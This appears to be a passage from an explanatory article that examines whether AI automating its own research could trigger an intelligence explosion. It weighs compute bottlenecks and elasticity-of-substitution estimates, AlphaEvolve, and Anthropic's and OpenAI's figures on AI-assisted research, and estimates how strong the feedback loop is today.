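Forethought's full model also accounts for the limits of working in parallel. A thousand researchers working at once duplicate work, get in each other's way, and share a fixed supply of computing power for experiments. This doesn't change whether progress accelerates, but it makes any acceleration much weaker. At Forethought's middle estimates, each doubling at first takes about 97% as long as the last, compared with 89% under the simple formula. Forethought estimated a roughly 60% chance that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in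 one year, and a roughly 20% chance of more than ten years. It describes these figures as rough and partly guesswork.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general case for diminishing returns in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that a claim of rapid growth sustained over many orders of magnitude needs unusually strong evidence, and that experience is evidence against it. Good ideas tend to become harder to find. For instance, keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. He also argues that growth stops when even one essential part of a process can't keep up, and that large increases in computing power have often brought only modest improvements in performance.

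The chip example is weaker evidence against acceleration than it seems. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, over four decades in which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. This implies an *r* of about 5, similar to Eth and Davidson's estimates for hardware. Progress can accelerate despite falling returns per researcher if discoveries also increase the number of researchers. Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because the simple model leaves out everything AI research needs besides thinking.

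### Experiments need chips too

Testing an idea in AI research usually requires training models. A million AIs doing this research could propose ideas far faster than a fixed number of chips could test them. The AIs also need chips to run on, so giving them more chips leaves fewer for experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is 2, a company responds to a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute by using 2% more compute per researcher. A common formula for the speed of research is

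$$\text{speed} = \left(\tfrac12 K^{\rho}+\tfrac12 L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho = 1-\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

where *K* is compute for experiments, *L* is the amount of thinking, and σ is the elasticity. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *KL*. The table keeps *K* at its present level and shows how many times as fast research becomes with more thinking.

| Elasticity | With 100 times as much thinking | With unlimited thinking |
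|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | no limit |

When the elasticity of substitution between two inputs is below 1, the scarce input eventually limits total output. Epoch AI used this to argue against an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, citing an estimate of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would speed it up by a factor of less than six.

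In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected data on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and fitted two models to the same 27 observations. The first gave an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that thinking could easily replace compute. The second gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking without extra experiments achieves nothing.

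The two models give different results because they define the second input differently. In the first, it is raw compute. The price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which usually happens when the cheaper input can replace the more expensive one. In the second, the input is experiments about as large as the newest AI models. If the price of compute halves while the newest models become ten times as large, each experiment costs five times as much. The companies spent a growing share on these experiments even as their price rose faster than wages, which suggests that the companies had no good substitute for them.

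Both results rest on poor data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at most companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. The second model is especially sensitive to this assumption because a fixed ratio keeps the number of large experiments the same every year. The ratio may also be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, though the two sources may define research compute differently.

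Davidson replied to the compute objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He points out that economists usually estimate the elasticity from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. Their estimates also come from adding workers, not smarter ones. When Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers what would happen if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee rather than its median one, the median answer was that progress would be six times as fast.

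Davidson also argues that if algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with models of a given ability. A sceptic might answer that only experiments close to the size of the newest models count. Davidson responds that progress in algorithms has not slowed over the past decade, even though the world has been able to run fewer and fewer of these experiments because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips.

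This reply makes an elasticity near zero hard to believe, because progress should then have slowed as the number of large experiments fell. It doesn't rule out 0.7, because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same decade and could have made up for part of the shortage. Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between about 0.83 and 1. The table shows that in this range, the shortage of compute makes little difference to the first hundredfold increase in thinking but could matter a great deal later. He put the chance of a software explosion at 10–40%, defining an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

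Better algorithms may depend on larger machines in another way. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that pre-training algorithms improved about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times a year for small ones. If new algorithms help mainly at larger scales, an AI with fixed hardware could invent excellent algorithms that it can't benefit from. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models, and AIs with fixed hardware would look for a different kind.

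New models also take months to train. If the AI used every improvement to train a larger model, training time would limit how fast it could improve. Eth and Davidson suggest that it could use part of each improvement to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for instance, the next run could take a third as long and still have ten times the effective compute. They expect training time to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

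### What AI has done for its own development

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, is a clear case of an AI improving the process that produces it. A language model proposes changes to a program, and software runs each new version and scores it. The best versions become the starting points for more proposals. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve sped up an important computation in the training of Gemini, the model it runs on, by 23%. Whitfill and Wu report that this cut total training time by 1%, which is about a day in a three-month training run. The speedup is lasting and verified, but it frees far too little computing power to find another of the same size.

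Anthropic has published more figures than most companies about AI's part in its own research. All the figures in this table are its own.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up that Claude achieved on test code for training a small model | about 3 times (May 2025) | about 52 times (April 2026) |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | about 8 times as much (second quarter of 2026) |
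| Research decisions on which Claude did better than people | 50% (models from 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

These changes are large, but none directly measures how fast AI improves. Making one piece of test code 52 times as fast doesn't speed up research by the same factor, and developers have already tuned the code they use for their largest models. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, no rewrite can more than double its speed. More lines of code may also mean longer programs rather than better ones.

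Parts of the work that the AI doesn't speed up can limit the gains. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic now struggle to review all the code Claude produces, which the company calls a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that AI systems can't yet design and develop their own successors without people, and that this isn't inevitable. But it reports rapid progress on some of the necessary skills. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data, the success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall, because its measurements haven't begun to level off.

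OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. This shows that its researchers find the models useful enough to use scarce chips on them. But the figure doesn't measure how much the research improved as a result, and the share could still be small if it started out tiny.

Researchers' impressions of their productivity are unreliable. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The models have improved a great deal since then, but people may still misjudge how much AI helps them.

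Less evidence comes from outside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and others in which AI-generated research ideas got high ratings compared with people's ideas. They also cite Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, who reported in 2026 on four attempts at autonomous research by AI and found weaknesses both in taste (judging which ideas are worth pursuing) and in carrying out the work. Four attempts are too few to estimate how often such research succeeds.

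The companies' own test results are mixed as well. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems. The tests also use benchmark questions, which differ from the problems that come up when a company trains a real model.

### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how close AI development is to self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would speed up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed the same. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7 on this scale.

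By one estimate, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of effort has come with about one doubling of efficiency (an *r* of 1). Judging from past models, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For progress to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double the productivity of AI research, so each point has to raise it by about 15%.

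To see how much each point actually adds, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. They assumed that the earlier model gave researchers no benefit and used the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview as a generous estimate of the later benefit. The gain per point is then

$$4^{1/16}-1 \approx 9\%$$

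At this rate, 4.5 points make research about 1.5 times as productive, not twice, so Yudkowsky's *k* is about 0.56. If the true gain was only twofold, *k* is about 0.28.

The estimate is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points added about 19%, above the threshold. But the fourfold figure is probably too high, and it covers only people's work, one of the inputs to research. The calculation also uses 2024 data on algorithmic progress and assumes better algorithms help equally at every scale.

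A loop that crosses the threshold may not stay above it. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total compute by 45%, but no further improvement to it can cut the total by more than half. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where a computer can check the results using little compute.

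Revenue could strengthen the loop. If better models earn more, a company can buy more chips for training and experiments, which leads to better models. Cunningham and colleagues expect this larger loop to be slower because it depends on customers, investors and construction.

They also think AI's progress could accelerate in improving algorithms but not in most other work, because algorithms, mathematics and software are relatively easy to check, while progress elsewhere may depend on data that is slow to collect. An AI could then keep getting better at redesigning itself without becoming much more intelligent in the broad sense, unless one of its discoveries, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, also helped with everything else.
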